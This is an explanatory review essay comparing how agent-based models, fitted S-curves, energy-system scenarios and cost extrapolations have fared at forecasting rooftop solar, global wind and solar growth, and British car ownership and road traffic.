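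The forecast also depended heavily on one assumption about neighbours. The best model assumes that each additional system within a mile adds the same amount to the appeal of installing solar, but it would be just as natural to assume that each one adds less than the last. When the researchers made the effect grow with the square root of the number of systems, the error rose to 37.7%. When they used the logarithm instead, it rose to 54.7%, worse than the Bass model.

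A modeller in 2012 could not have known from the theory which version to use. Souyris and colleagues chose one by comparing errors on the same five quarters for which they report the win, so the 15.6% figure is not a clean out-of-sample result. It would have been cleaner to choose the version using the 2011 data and score it once on the later quarters. The bias probably does not explain the whole lead over the Bass model, since every version in their main comparison with a constant neighbour effect had an error of 26% or less.

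Souyris and colleagues blame the Bass model's failure on the missing S-shape, and their fitted values, p = 0.0005 and q = 0.046 per quarter, support this. By the formula for the peak of a Bass curve, these values imply that quarterly adoptions would be highest 96 quarters after the start, in early 2028. By March 2012 the fitted curve had reached less than 4% of its ceiling, so the estimate of that ceiling was close to a guess.

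However, a wrong ceiling mostly affects forecasts years ahead, so the 47% error over five quarters more likely comes from the starting point. The researchers used a version of the Bass model that predicts new adopters from the date alone, so its forecast does not start from the number of systems Austin actually had in March 2012. The household model starts with every existing system on the map.

A straight line through the last few years of quarterly sales, or a naive forecast that repeats the latest quarter, would have been a fairer comparison. Both start near the current level, and neither requires an assumed ceiling. Souyris and colleagues tested neither, so their result shows that a good household model beat a badly placed curve, but not whether it would have beaten a simple trend.

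The test period was also difficult for any trend extrapolation because Austin Energy cut its rebate from $3.75 to $2.00 a watt on 11 June 2012, with immediate effect. The household model's forecast did not include the cut either, because it used the projected fall in price rather than the actual rebates. The model's accuracy therefore does not show that it can predict how households respond to a known change in the rebate, which is what the researchers later used it for.

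### Rules learned from individual records in San Diego

The Austin model uses a decision rule that economists wrote down in advance, while the San Diego County researchers let the data determine more of the rule. Vorobeychik (2013) set out the San Diego plan in *Design of Social and Economic Incentives and Information Campaigns*. Each agent is a homeowner without panels. The program uses demographics, costs and savings, the choices of friends and neighbours, and the information the homeowner has seen to predict whether that person will buy panels. The plan also called for testing the model on data not used for calibration.

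Rebate records describe only people who bought solar panels, so Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting rooftop solar adoption using agent-based modeling*, first used linear regressions to estimate the missing details for everyone else. They then fitted a logistic regression that predicts a household's probability of buying from its characteristics, and used it to model the agents' decisions in a simulation.

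Lakkaraju, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Data-driven agent-based modeling, with application to rooftop solar adoption*, compared this approach, which learns rules from individual records, with an agent-based model whose parameters they had tuned to the total number of adopters. The model with learned rules predicted a held-out sequence of later decisions substantially better and gave a useful range of uncertainty around its forecast.

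The result is unsurprising, since many model settings can reproduce total adoption but fewer can also reproduce which households bought solar. Zhang and Vorobeychik, who recommend calibrating on individual records in their review, were both on the San Diego team, so a comparison by researchers with no stake in the method would be stronger evidence.

In the San Diego model, rebates like those of the California Solar Initiative changed adoption only slightly. That state programme began in 2007 with a goal of 1,940 megawatts by 2016. OurEnergyPolicy's *California's solar subsidies have little impact on adoption trends* notes that installations passed 2,000 megawatts and that many people called the programme a great success. The Department of Energy, which funded the modelling work, describes the effect of rebates as far weaker than researchers had previously believed and suggests marketing that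 uses peer effects instead. Lakkaraju and colleagues found that giving free systems to low-income households worked much better than any rebate they tried.

Free systems have an advantage over rebates because they usually go to households that would not have bought panels, and those panels may then influence the neighbours. Rebates also go to people who would have bought anyway. The small effect of rebates is less certain. Households in the county faced much the same rebate rates at any one time, and the rates fell while panels became cheaper and more common, so a regression cannot easily separate the effect of the rebate from other changes over those years.

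### What a survey added in Austin

Before the study by Souyris and colleagues, Robinson and Rai (2015) built an agent-based model from the same Austin data in *Agent-based modeling of energy technology adoption*. The model gives each household a budget and an attitude towards solar. A household installs panels only if its attitude is above a threshold and the payback time is short enough given what it feels able to afford. Attitudes change as households exchange views with contacts in a small-world network.

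Property records don't include attitudes, so the team used survey answers and a regression that accounts for location to estimate a starting attitude for every household in the city. The simulation starts with data up to the end of 2007 and runs forward. According to Zhang and Vorobeychik, the team tuned six parameters, including the attitude threshold and the shape of the network, to match past adoption, and then mainly checked the simulation's totals rather than individual decisions.

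*Determinants of spatio-temporal patterns of energy technology adoption* (Robinson and Rai, 2015) describes simpler versions of the model that the team also tried. Rai presented the results to the Texas grid operator in *Drivers of Residential PV Adoption* (2015). The financial part of the decision was enough to predict how fast and how far solar would spread across the city, but attitudes and social contact mattered for predicting where the panels would appear and what kind of household would buy them.

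The survey added little to the forecast of total adoption. A utility deciding which local lines to reinforce needs a map of where adoption is likely, which a Bass curve fitted to the city's total cannot provide. The forward-looking model also breaks its forecast down by area and home value, but Souyris and colleagues scored it only on the citywide number of adopters, so their test gives little evidence of whether it predicts the right locations.

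The two Austin models differ in how much they depend on neighbours' influence. When Souyris and colleagues removed the neighbour effect from their best model, its error on total adoption rose from 15.6% to 38.4%. The other model needed almost no social influence to match the total. The difference may arise because the number of nearby systems rose almost continuously, as did public familiarity with solar and the number of firms selling it. A term for neighbours can then pick up the effect of anything else that grew over the same years. The distinction matters for policy because a true peer effect multiplies the benefit of each subsidised system, while a general rise in familiarity does not.

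### What happens when a rebate ends

The Austin researchers used their household model mainly to simulate rebate programmes, because a curve fitted to total adoption has no term for a rebate deadline. In the basic experiment, buyers pay $1.34 a watt after subsidies until a date announced in advance, and $2.49 afterwards. The simulation runs to the end of 2017.

Adoption speeds up as a rebate's deadline approaches and drops once it has passed. A rebate that never ends leads to more adoption than no rebate but, surprisingly, to less than a rebate with any of the end dates tested. Households with no deadline put off buying, which leaves fewer solar roofs to influence others, so more people wait.

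The best date to end the low price depends on the goal. Ending it after 48 quarters gives 38.6 megawatts by the end of 2017, the most of any single end date. Ending it after 36 quarters gives 36.4 megawatts but saves about 9% more carbon, because more of the panels start working earlier. Lowering the rebate in three steps can also save money in a short programme. Three steps reached 31.7 megawatts for $22.8 million, compared with 31.6 megawatts for $25.6 million when the rebate ended in one step.

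More generous rebates did much less than a well-chosen deadline. Cutting every household's price to 20% below its level under the actual programme raised adopters from 8,154 to 8,480, or 4%. This added about $3.2 million to the programme's cost, or roughly $10,000 per extra adopter, about twice the average rebate cost per adopter. The result resembles the San Diego finding that larger rebates mostly go to people who were going to buy anyway. Offering more to urban households and less to rural ones gained only 58 adopters for almost the same budget.

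One reason to be careful with the result about endless rebates is that the simulated households know the end date years ahead. Souyris and colleagues write that Austin Energy announces its rebate schedule well in advance, but they also describe an overnight cut in June 2012, which no household could have foreseen that early.

The neighbour effect is also unstable. When the researchers refitted the model with three more quarters of data, the weight on neighbours fell from 0.049 to 0.022 in suburban areas and from 0.036 to 0.013 in urban ones. Van den Bulte and Lilien found the same kind of drift in the Bass model. The policy simulations use the earlier, higher values and assume that the effect of each extra system never weakens. Under those assumptions, and ignoring the option to wait, a suburban household with nothing to gain financially would have a 13% chance of buying in each quarter once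 there were 100 systems within a mile, compared with 0.1% if there were none. A smaller neighbour effect would weaken the case against the endless rebate.

### Forecasts that later events could test

One Austin forecast was made before the outcome was known. In July 2015, Rai used the agent-based model to predict 5,147 adopters by 2020 and 5,452 by 2025. Souyris and colleagues later reported that the actual number at the end of 2017 was about 7.4% below one of their simulations. Their simulated programmes reach roughly 8,000 adopters by then, so the real number was about 7,500, some 2,000 more than Rai had forecast for 2025.

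Much of the error probably came from the assumption in Rai's scenario that the federal tax credit would fall from 30% to 10% in 2017. Under the law at the time, the credit for homeowners would have expired at the end of 2016, but Congress extended it at 30% in December 2015. An agent-based model can represent a tax credit, but someone still has to predict what Congress will do. A proper test of this explanation would be to rerun the 2015 model with the credit left at 30%. The CoMSES catalogue lists no code for Robinson and Rai's model, so an outsider would have to rebuild it first.

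A straight-line extrapolation would have forecast Austin's solar adoption better than the agent-based model did. Austin had about 3,000 systems in mid-2013, and the scores in the five-quarter test imply around 200 new adopters per quarter. At that pace, the city would have had about 6,600 systems by the end of 2017, which is about 12% too low. The agent-based forecast was at least 30% too low. The straight line came closer partly by luck, because extending it implicitly assumes that subsidies will continue much as before, and the federal credit did.

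The 7.4% gap reflects both the model's error and the effect of a different policy, because the simulation used the rebate schedule that performed best, not the one Austin had. It is therefore weaker evidence for the forward-looking model than it looks, though Souyris and colleagues treat it as a sign that their method is credible.

The main American planning tool for rooftop solar, dGen, combines the two methods. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory designed it to calculate payback times for representative customers in each area and convert them into a maximum market share. A Bass curve then determines how fast the market approaches that share. Basing the maximum on customers' finances addresses the curve's worst weakness, but the speed still comes from past sales under past policies.

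The simulated rush before a deadline has better support than the simulation's numerical forecasts. Souyris and colleagues cite research that found Austin households bought earlier to beat scheduled rebate cuts, and hybrid car buyers did the same before a tax credit shrank. In April 2023, California cut by about three-quarters the credit that new solar owners receive for power they send to the grid. Households hurried to apply under the old terms, and applications fell steeply afterwards. But most people would expect such a rush even without a simulation. The claim that would change a utility's decision is that a permanent rebate produces fewer solar roofs than a temporary one. Testing it would require comparing similar cities, some with permanent rebates and some with temporary ones.

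## Forecasts of the world's wind and solar power

A forecast of the world's solar power has to cover rooftops, solar farms and the policies of about 200 governments, so few forecasters try to simulate individual buyers. Most either fit a curve to past totals or use an energy-system model, a set of equations that matches the supply of electricity and fuels to demand in each region. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the best-known projections from such a model in its annual *World Energy Outlook*.

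### The International Energy Agency's record on solar

The International Energy Agency's 2010 outlook projected that the world would install less than 10 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels a year and have about 85 GW by 2017. The actual total was 402 GW, according to DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018). The outlook also projected 470 GW of nuclear capacity for 2017, but the actual figure was 353 GW.

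Researchers at LUT University in Finland reviewed all the outlooks from 1993 to 2022. In a summary for pv magazine, they report that the projections of total energy demand were mostly accurate, but those of wind and especially solar power were far too low. Total demand is much easier to project, since it grew by only about 1.4% a year over the past decade.

The solar projections were too low in the same way each year. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a chart by the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares yearly solar installations with the main scenario of each outlook. Every year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, but the scenario then kept installations near that level for decades. The outlooks of the late 2010s projected around 100 GW a year, whereas the world installed 605 GW in 2025 by the IEA's own count.

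Errors in a growth rate compound quickly. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) reports that the IEA expected solar capacity to grow by 16% to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010, but that it grew by 38% a year on average. Capacity that grows 19% a year, a rate within the IEA's range, is 5.7 times as large after a decade, while capacity that grows 38% a year is 25 times as large. Even the environmental group Greenpeace, which had reason to be optimistic about solar, published projections that were too low.

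### Why a detailed model missed

Energy-system models represent power stations, fuels and costs in detail. They typically add a technology once it is the cheapest way to meet demand, within the policies and limits that the modeller sets. Their results therefore depend heavily on assumptions about costs, and Creutzig argues that modellers overestimated the cost of solar and underestimated the cost of its competitors. Many models also allowed too little for technological learning, the fall in a product's cost as manufacturers make more of it. The cost of solar panels fell by about 23% each time the installed total doubled.

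Koomey shows why constant annual installations of solar panels are hard to reconcile with the way panel costs fall as total capacity grows. If the world had kept installing 100 GW a year for 20 years after 2017, the total would have risen from about 400 GW to 2,400 GW, or 2.6 doublings. At the historical rate of a 20% to 25% fall in cost per doubling, the cost of panels would have roughly halved. Yet in the scenario, buyers install no more panels each year than before, even though panels are much cheaper.

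Koomey suggests that the IEA's model may contain fixed limits on wind and solar, meant to represent the difficulty of running a grid on them. This is a guess, but Koomey and colleagues had earlier found several such limits in an American government model, and these limits blocked wind power even when the researchers added a high carbon tax.

Creutzig's other explanations concern behaviour. Energy-system models often reduce many climate policies to a single carbon price, which poorly represents Germany's guaranteed payments to owners of solar panels. The models also assume that society always picks the cheapest option, but many homeowners paid extra for solar. An agent-based model could include those homeowners and the guaranteed payments, but it would still have needed a realistic forecast of panel costs.

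### Whether a scenario can be wrong

An IEA spokesperson responded to critics by telling DW that the outlook contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions". The agency repeats the point in *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, which accompanied the 2025 outlook. Each scenario describes what would happen under certain conditions, and the main one has usually assumed that governments would keep to the policies they had already adopted or announced. If governments later did more, the scenario was not wrong, because its condition no longer held.

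Stronger policies account for some of the gap but probably not most of it. The outlooks also include scenarios that start from a goal, such as limiting global warming, and work out how the world could reach it. Pielke's *Hits and Misses* shows from the LUT data that solar installations far exceeded even these scenarios. If stronger policies were the whole cause, installations should have fallen between the main scenarios and the ambitious ones. The comparison isn't decisive, because a scenario can reach a climate goal with little solar if it has a lot of nuclear power, and the ambitious scenarios assumed more nuclear power than the world built.

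The IEA's five-year reports on renewable energy are better evidence, because the agency does call them forecasts. Evans (2016), in *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?*, found the same pattern in these reports. After a record 153 GW of new renewable capacity in 2015, the IEA expected 148 GW in 2016, 134 GW in 2017 and 131 GW in 2018. According to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), installations have set a record in each of the past 23 years, so they exceeded 153 GW in all three. Repeating the 2015 figure would have given a more accurate forecast for each year.

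The critics' scenarios can also be inaccurate. A 2017 LUT scenario of a fully renewable power system implied about 3,500 GW of solar by 2025, a quarter more than the roughly 2,800 GW the IEA counted. It also started from a goal, so the IEA's defence applies to it as well.

### The slowdown of 2026

For years the IEA wrongly forecast flat solar installations, but one of these forecasts may be about to come true. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* reports that in October 2025 the agency expected nearly 600 GW of new solar that year, followed by a slight slowdown from 2026 to 2028. The 2025 figure was easy to get right so late in the year, so the slowdown is a better test of the forecast. By late 2026 the predicted slowdown looked too mild. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF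 cut its forecast for 2026 from 649 GW to 556 GW on 30 November.

Most of that cut came from China, where BloombergNEF expects 243 GW, 37% less than in 2025. In June 2025 China replaced fixed payments for solar power with competitive auctions. Developers hurried to finish projects before the change, much as Austin's households hurried to beat rebate cuts, and installations then slowed. A curve fitted to the world's total could not have predicted when China would change its rules.

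The exponential curve would have done worse than the IEA here. According to the trade association SolarPower Europe, cited in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026), yearly solar installations grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Extending the 2023 growth rate for two more years would have given a forecast of more than 1,500 GW for 2025, compared with the actual 664 GW.

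Estimates of the solar capacity installed in the same year also differ. Elshurafa, in *Trends in Global Solar Photovoltaic Installation in 2025*, gives the think tank Ember's figure of 647 GW and the IEA's of 605 GW, and SolarPower Europe's is higher still. A forecast that misses one estimate by less than 10% may therefore match another.

### Learning from countries that started early

*Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) still fits curves, but to individual countries. It forecasts the share of the world's electricity that comes from onshore wind and from solar panels. World totals for a young technology contain almost no information about its ceiling, but some countries started early and have already reached the later part of the curve. The paper uses their records to estimate how the rest of the world might develop.

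They first dated each country's take-off, the year in which erratic early growth turns into consistent growth. An algorithm fitted many lines with bends to the country's record and picked the earliest year in which the line very probably turned upwards. They left earlier data, which mostly reflect trial projects and failures, out of the curve fitting. The typical country took off when wind supplied 0.8% of its electricity or solar 1%. By 2023, wind had taken off in 63 countries and solar in 90.

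Next, they fitted a logistic curve to each country's growth after take-off. They also calculated G, the share of electricity that the technology gains in its fastest year. In terms of the growth constant, b, and the ceiling, m, the formula is:

G = b × m / 4

The estimated ceiling changes a lot as new data arrive, but G is fairly stable. For example, a ceiling of 20% with a growth constant of 0.5 and a ceiling of 25% with a growth constant of 0.4 both give a G of 2.5 percentage points a year. Data from the years of fastest growth can therefore determine G even if they fit several ceilings equally well.

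A single S-curve did not describe many countries. Growth often slowed after a peak and then picked up again, usually because a government changed its policy, and the researchers call each of these bursts a pulse. Growth in Australia and China was faster after the first pulse than during it, while in the United States and Japan it was similar or slower. A curve fitted during the lull would have predicted that the technology was close to its ceiling. To allow for a second pulse, the researchers added two logistic curves together, the second starting later than the first:

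S(t) = m₁ / (1 + e^(−b₁(t − t₁))) + m₂ / (1 + e^(−b₂(t − t₂)))

They then had to work out how national curves combine into a world total. The real world provides only one example, so they simulated 13,000 worlds for each technology. Each world has 150 countries of realistic sizes, and each country follows a single or double logistic curve with some random noise. They drew each country's take-off year, growth constant and ceiling at random from wide ranges.

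The researchers knew the full history of each artificial world, so they could hide the later years and test what could be predicted from the early ones. For each world they cut off the national records at several dates and summarised what remained: how many countries had passed half their estimated ceiling, how much of the world market those countries made up, and the median and spread of their b and G. A machine-learning method called a random forest then learned to predict the world's b and G from these summaries. A random forest combines many decision trees, which each sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than 20 countries have passed the halfway point. The version used here gives a range of likely values instead of a single one.

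Finally, the researchers ran the trained forest on the real national records. It returned a range of values for the world's b and G, and each pair of values defines a curve that starts from the current share of electricity. They call the procedure PROLONG.

### Hindcasts against simpler curves

Jakhmola and colleagues tested PROLONG by giving it data only up to 2015 and comparing its forecasts with wind and solar's actual shares of the world's electricity in 2023. They did the same with an exponential and a logistic curve fitted to the world total.

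| Method | Onshore wind, 2023 | Error | Solar, 2023 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 7% | – | 5.3% | – |
| PROLONG, median | 7.8% | +11% | 4.8% | −9% |
| Exponential curve | 13% | +86% | 12% | +126% |
| Logistic curve | 5% | −29% | 1.5% | −72% |

PROLONG also gave ranges meant to have a 50% chance of containing the outcome. The solar range, 3.6% to 6.3%, contained the actual share, but the wind range, 7.1% to 8.8%, just missed it.

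The two simple curves erred in opposite directions, which suggests combining them. The geometric mean of the exponential and logistic forecasts (the square root of their product) is 8.1% for wind and 4.2% for solar, within 15% and 20% of the actual shares, respectively. Two cases are weak evidence, and the actual outcome won't always lie between the curves. But such a combination would have been a harder benchmark than either curve alone, and Jakhmola and colleagues did not include one. They did test a third simple method, which fits a logistic curve to each country and adds up the results, and PROLONG beat that too.

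The researchers repeated the exercise for combined-cycle gas turbines (a type of efficient gas power station), nuclear power and mobile phones, which have all largely finished spreading around the world. PROLONG had smaller errors than the simple methods for all three, especially in the early and middle stages of growth. Because mobile phones spread through ordinary consumer demand while nuclear power depended on governments, these results give less reason to suspect that the researchers shaped PROLONG around the wind and solar records.

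Across horizons of 1 to 30 years, PROLONG typically scored below 0.5 on a symmetric version of the mean absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. A forecast two-thirds too high scores 0.5. The exponential and logistic curves often scored above 1.0, the score for a forecast three times the actual value. PROLONG is therefore much more accurate, but its long-range forecasts can still be far off.

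The hindcasts are not fully out-of-sample. The researchers trained one version of the model on worlds with single S-curves, one on worlds with double curves and one on a mixture, and kept whichever version scored best for each technology, a choice similar to the one Souyris and colleagues made with their Austin model. The researchers also knew about the pulses before they designed a model to allow for them. A stricter test would have been to choose one version using data on gas turbines, nuclear power and mobile phones, then apply it once to wind and solar.

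Hindcasts from several starting years also came closer to the actual growth of wind and solar than the IEA's main scenarios from the same years. Those scenarios assume that policies stay roughly as they are, while the national records PROLONG uses already include the effects of past policy changes. PROLONG therefore implicitly forecasts that policy will keep changing about as often, and as helpfully, as before.

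### A first check on the new forecast

PROLONG's current forecast starts from 2023, so the years since then offer an early test. For solar, the researchers describe the middle of their range as a logistic curve with a ceiling of about 21% of the world's electricity, which takes 20 years to rise from a tenth to nine-tenths of that ceiling. This implies a growth constant of 0.22 and a G of 1.15 percentage points a year. Starting from 5.3% in 2023, the curve reaches 7.2% in 2025, 12.8% in 2030 and 19.6% in 2040. It closely matches the study's median forecasts of 12.3% for 2030 and 19.6% for 2040.

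Solar's actual share in 2025 was already over 8%, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Solar generation rose that year by 600 terawatt-hours to about 2,800, while the world's demand for electricity grew by about 3%, so solar's share rose by at least 1.5 percentage points. That is faster than in any year of the middle forecast, but it is compatible with the wider range, which includes a 5% chance that solar will exceed 18.1% in 2030. The slump in installations in 2026 may bring growth back towards the middle of the range, though with a delay, because panels installed late in 2025 had their first full year of generation in 2026.

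Jakhmola and colleagues expected this kind of error. They advise against relying on PROLONG to forecast less than five years ahead, because the national data lag behind events. Over such periods, industry forecasts based on lists of planned projects are usually more accurate.

The forecast gives a 90% chance that solar will supply between 9.8% and 46.5% of the world's electricity in 2050. The range reflects how little anyone can infer from the present, but it is too wide to be much help to a planner deciding how much electricity storage to build. The forecast is more informative about targets. In 2023, governments at the UN climate conference pledged to triple the world's renewable capacity by 2030, and the forecast gives them only about a 5% chance of doing so.

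### Countries that differ but don't decide

PROLONG simulates countries by fitting curves to many of them, instead of to a single unit, and combining them with a statistical rule. It is not an agent-based model, because no government in it compares costs and no country copies its neighbour the way countries did in Swinerd and McNaught's simulation.

PROLONG's success suggests that differences between adopters can improve a forecast even when the forecaster has no theory of why they adopt. Austin's household model needed information on roofs, bills and expectations about future prices, while PROLONG needs only the fact that Denmark is further along than India and the assumption that India's growth will go through similar stages.

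That assumption fails if a political event has no precedent in the national records. Jakhmola and colleagues say that their model cannot capture abrupt shifts such as those that follow geopolitical upheaval. The model also leaves out physical limits in particular countries, such as how much sunny land is available.

Including 150 countries helps less than it might seem, because China alone installed 57% of the world's new solar capacity in 2025. A single change in its payment rules can outweigh events in a hundred smaller markets. Like any fitted curve, the model also can't be used to answer what-if questions, such as how developers will respond to China's auctions.

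### Extrapolating costs instead of capacity

Some forecasters extend the trend in a technology's cost and then work out its uptake from that. A cost curve doesn't need an estimate of how many people will eventually buy, which is the number that defeats an early S-curve. There are two common versions. In one, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, as in Moore's law for computer chips. In the other, known as Wright's law or the experience curve, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

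cost = C₀ × (N / N₀)^(−w)

C₀ is the cost when cumulative production was N₀, N is cumulative production now, and w sets the speed of learning. A fall of 23% per doubling corresponds to a w of about 0.38.

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how far to trust the yearly version in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), using the cost records of 66 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes by a constant amount each year plus a random shock. Later shocks do not cancel earlier ones, so the uncertainty grows with the horizon. If shocks in different years are independent, the variance of the error after h years is approximately:

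σ² × (h + h²/n)

Here σ is the typical size of a yearly shock and n is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks and the second from errors in the estimated trend. Suppose a technology now costs $100, the trend is a fall of about 10% a year, σ is 0.15 and there are 30 years of data. The central forecast for ten years ahead is $37, with about a two-thirds chance that the cost will lie between $21 and $64. Farmer and Lafond's full version also allows shocks in neighbouring years to be related. They found in hindcasts that the predicted spread of errors worked well across technologies, and they used the method to forecast the cost of solar panels.

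Rupert Way and colleagues, including Farmer, applied cost extrapolation to the whole energy system in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022). They forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. Their forecasts depend on how much of each technology the world installs, so they calculated costs for three scenarios. They concluded that a fast move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars. Wright's law alone doesn't predict which scenario will happen. A forecaster who uses it to predict uptake also has to specify how buyers respond to lower prices, and one who assumes fast growth will get low costs as a result.

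Costs have since fallen faster than a simple experience curve would imply. Kizhakedath (2026), in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*, reports figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency, which counted 2,393 GW of solar capacity in 2025. The world had about 40 GW at the end of 2010, so capacity doubled nearly six times. At 23% per doubling, costs would have fallen by 79%, to 21% of their 2010 level, but they fell by 88%, to 12%. The forecast would have been almost 80% too high, even for someone who knew how much solar the world would build. The comparison is rough, because the 23% describes panels alone and the 88% covers whole installations, including mounting and labour.

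Even so, cost extrapolation was much closer than the assumptions in the official forecasts. In 2016 Tim Buckley, an analyst at the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, told Evans that solar costs would probably keep falling by 5% to 10% a year, and put the IEA's assumption at 4%. An 88% fall over 15 years is about 13% a year.

The cost of large solar projects fell in each of the three years to 2025, as Way and colleagues expected, but three years is too short a period to test whether their range of uncertainty is the right width. Trade policy is already making prices harder to forecast from a smooth curve. Joule Post reports that panel prices in the United States rose by 35% in three months in 2026, ahead of new import restrictions, while European prices fell. The experience curve describes what panels cost to make, and American buyers may pay well above that for as long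 as the restrictions last.

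## Forecasts of car ownership and electric cars

Forecasters have estimated the ceiling on car ownership for about a century, so cars are a longer test of S-curves than solar panels. According to *Car Ownership Forecasting*, forecasters put Britain's "saturation point" at one million cars in 1927 and later raised it to a million and a quarter. Britain had that many cars by 1934 and over two million when the Second World War began.

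### Tanner's forecasts for Britain

In the 1960s British road planners relied on J. C. Tanner of the Road Research Laboratory, a government institute, who fitted logistic curves to car ownership. The Buchanan Report, an official study of traffic in towns, drew on Tanner's work and on evidence from the United States, where far more people already owned cars. The report's *Increase in the numbers of vehicles* (1963) put the number of vehicles in Great Britain at 10.5 million and forecast that ownership per person would level off around 2010. Its *Increase in traffic* (1963) forecast how far these vehicles would travel.

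| | Forecast in 1963 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in 1980 | 27 million | Reached in about 1998 |
| Vehicles in 2010 | 40 million | 35.6 million in 2014 |
| Population in 2010 | 74 million | About 63 million in 2014 |
| Vehicles per 1,000 people in 2010 | 540 | About 570 in 2014 |
| Time for traffic to treble | A little over 20 years | About 26 years |

The vehicle counts come from edie's *Survey shows transport statistics continue to rise* and the Department for Transport's *Transport Statistics Great Britain 2015* (2015). The traffic figures are those ministers gave Parliament, as printed in its official record, Hansard (1985) and Hansard (1993).

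The level forecast for 1980 was reached 18 years late, while the forecast of ownership per person half a century ahead was only about 5% too low. With early S-curves, the near future is usually easier to forecast than the ceiling. The American evidence may have helped Tanner estimate the ceiling, but the British data could not have been used to predict the oil crisis of 1973, after which traffic fell for a year and then grew slowly. The forecast total for 2010 was too high mainly because the population grew much less than officials had projected.

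The laboratory's success in estimating the ceiling was partly luck, because its later estimates kept changing. K. J. Button and A. D. Pearman described its method in the 1970s. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in a straight line as ownership rises and reaches zero at the ceiling. The laboratory therefore plotted each county's growth rate against its level of ownership and extended the line to zero growth. If a county with 200 cars per 1,000 people is growing at 6% a year and one with 300 is growing at 3%, the line reaches zero at 400 cars. If a good year for the economy adds two percentage points to both growth rates, the line reaches zero at 467, even though long-run demand for cars has not changed.

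Button and Pearman report in *The theory and practice of car ownership forecasting* that the estimated ceiling on car ownership depended heavily on the year of the data and tended to rise when researchers repeated the calculation. Whorf, an American forecaster, avoided the county data by trying arbitrary ceilings and keeping the one that fitted best, which offers even less protection against a wrong answer. In *Long-Term Forecasting of Vehicle Ownership and Road Traffic* (1978), Tanner compared earlier forecasts for 1975 with the outcome, and later changed the model.

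Button and Pearman also objected that a national curve gives the average number of cars per person, while a town planner needs to know how many households have no car, one car or several, because that determines how people travel. Local planners therefore sorted households by income, size and social status, assumed that average ownership in each group would stay the same, and forecast the number of households in each group. This method allows for differences between households, but it fails if a group's behaviour changes.

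### Road traffic

Car ownership leads to traffic, and official traffic forecasts have been too high at some times and too low at others. Hansard (1989) records that traffic growth exceeded the top of the official range in four of the five years from 1984 to 1988. Traffic grew by 27% over the whole period, while the top of the range implied 16%. The government replied that it had designed the forecasts for the long term.

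It then published new forecasts, which were far too high. According to Hansard (1990), they showed traffic growing by between 83% and 142% from 1988 to 2025. The Department for Transport's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain* (2026) give 342.6 billion vehicle miles for 2025, about 47% above the 1988 figure, so even the low forecast was a quarter too high.

Extrapolating past traffic in a straight line would have been no better. Traffic grew by about 12 billion vehicle kilometres a year between 1978 and 1988, and extending that to 2025 gives growth of 117%, near the middle of the official range. The official forecasts were based on economic growth rather than past traffic, but they also assumed that the conditions of the 1980s would continue for 37 years. The forecasts of the 1970s had allowed for a ceiling at around 2010, which proved more accurate. The Department for Transport's *Roads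 and traffic summary* (2011) shows that traffic fell in 2010 for the third year running, which had not happened since records began in 1949.

The national total also hid opposing trends among different groups. *Grow, peak or plateau* (Lyons and Goodwin, 2014) reports a meeting where British transport researchers discussed whether car use per person had peaked. Men and young people were driving less, women and old people were driving more, and car travel had fallen in London but risen in rural areas. Some of these changes began in the 1990s, well before the 2008 recession that officials blamed for the slowdown.

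Opposite trends can make a total look steadier than it is. Suppose half of all traffic comes from a group whose driving falls by 3% a year and half from a group whose driving rises by 3%. The total does not change in the first year, but after 20 years it is 17% higher, because the growing group now accounts for most of the traffic. A forecaster who extended the flat total would miss this growth. British traffic followed a mild version of this pattern between 2019 and 2025. Car traffic hardly changed and lorry traffic fell by about 5%, while van traffic rose by 10%, which accounts for the small rise in the total.

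Adding detail has not reliably improved the official forecasts. The Department for Transport's National Transport Model estimates in four steps how many trips people make, where they go, how they travel and which roads they use. It distinguishes many types of household and area, but it is not an agent-based model, because it calculates flows of trips instead of following people who influence one another. *National Transport Model 2008 Forecasts* (Jay, 2008) projected that traffic in England would grow by 32% between 2003 and 2025. Traffic in Great Britain grew by about 13% over the same period.

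Wrong inputs may explain much of that error. The Department for Transport's *Road Traffic Forecasts 2018* reports that the model came within 1% of total traffic in 2010 once analysts had put in the actual figures for the economy, population and fuel costs. A forecast of no change would have done nearly as well, because traffic in 2010 was only about 2% above its 2003 level. Forecasts published in 2015 were reliable for the national total but too high for London, where traffic was 2% to 6% below the bottom of the forecast range.

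The model of car ownership that feeds into these forecasts had a similar weakness. RAND's *Estimation of the National Car Ownership Model for Great Britain* compared an earlier version with the 2011 census and found that it performed well nationally but predicted too many cars in London. That version already modelled households but left out two of the most important differences between them, so the researchers added population density and a separate projection of how many people in each generation hold a driving licence.

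### A curve based on income

Dargay, Gately and Sommer took a different approach to the ceiling. In *Vehicle Ownership and Income Growth, Worldwide* (2007), they linked ownership to income instead of to time, using a Gompertz curve:

vehicles per 1,000 people = m × e^(−a × e^(−c × income))

Here a and c set the shape of the curve, and m is the ceiling, which is lower in countries with denser or more urban populations. The three economists estimated the curve using data from 45 countries between 1960 and 2002, so a poor country's forecast depends partly on what happened in richer ones as their incomes rose. PROLONG, Jakhmola and colleagues' wind and solar method, uses data from early adopters in much the same way.

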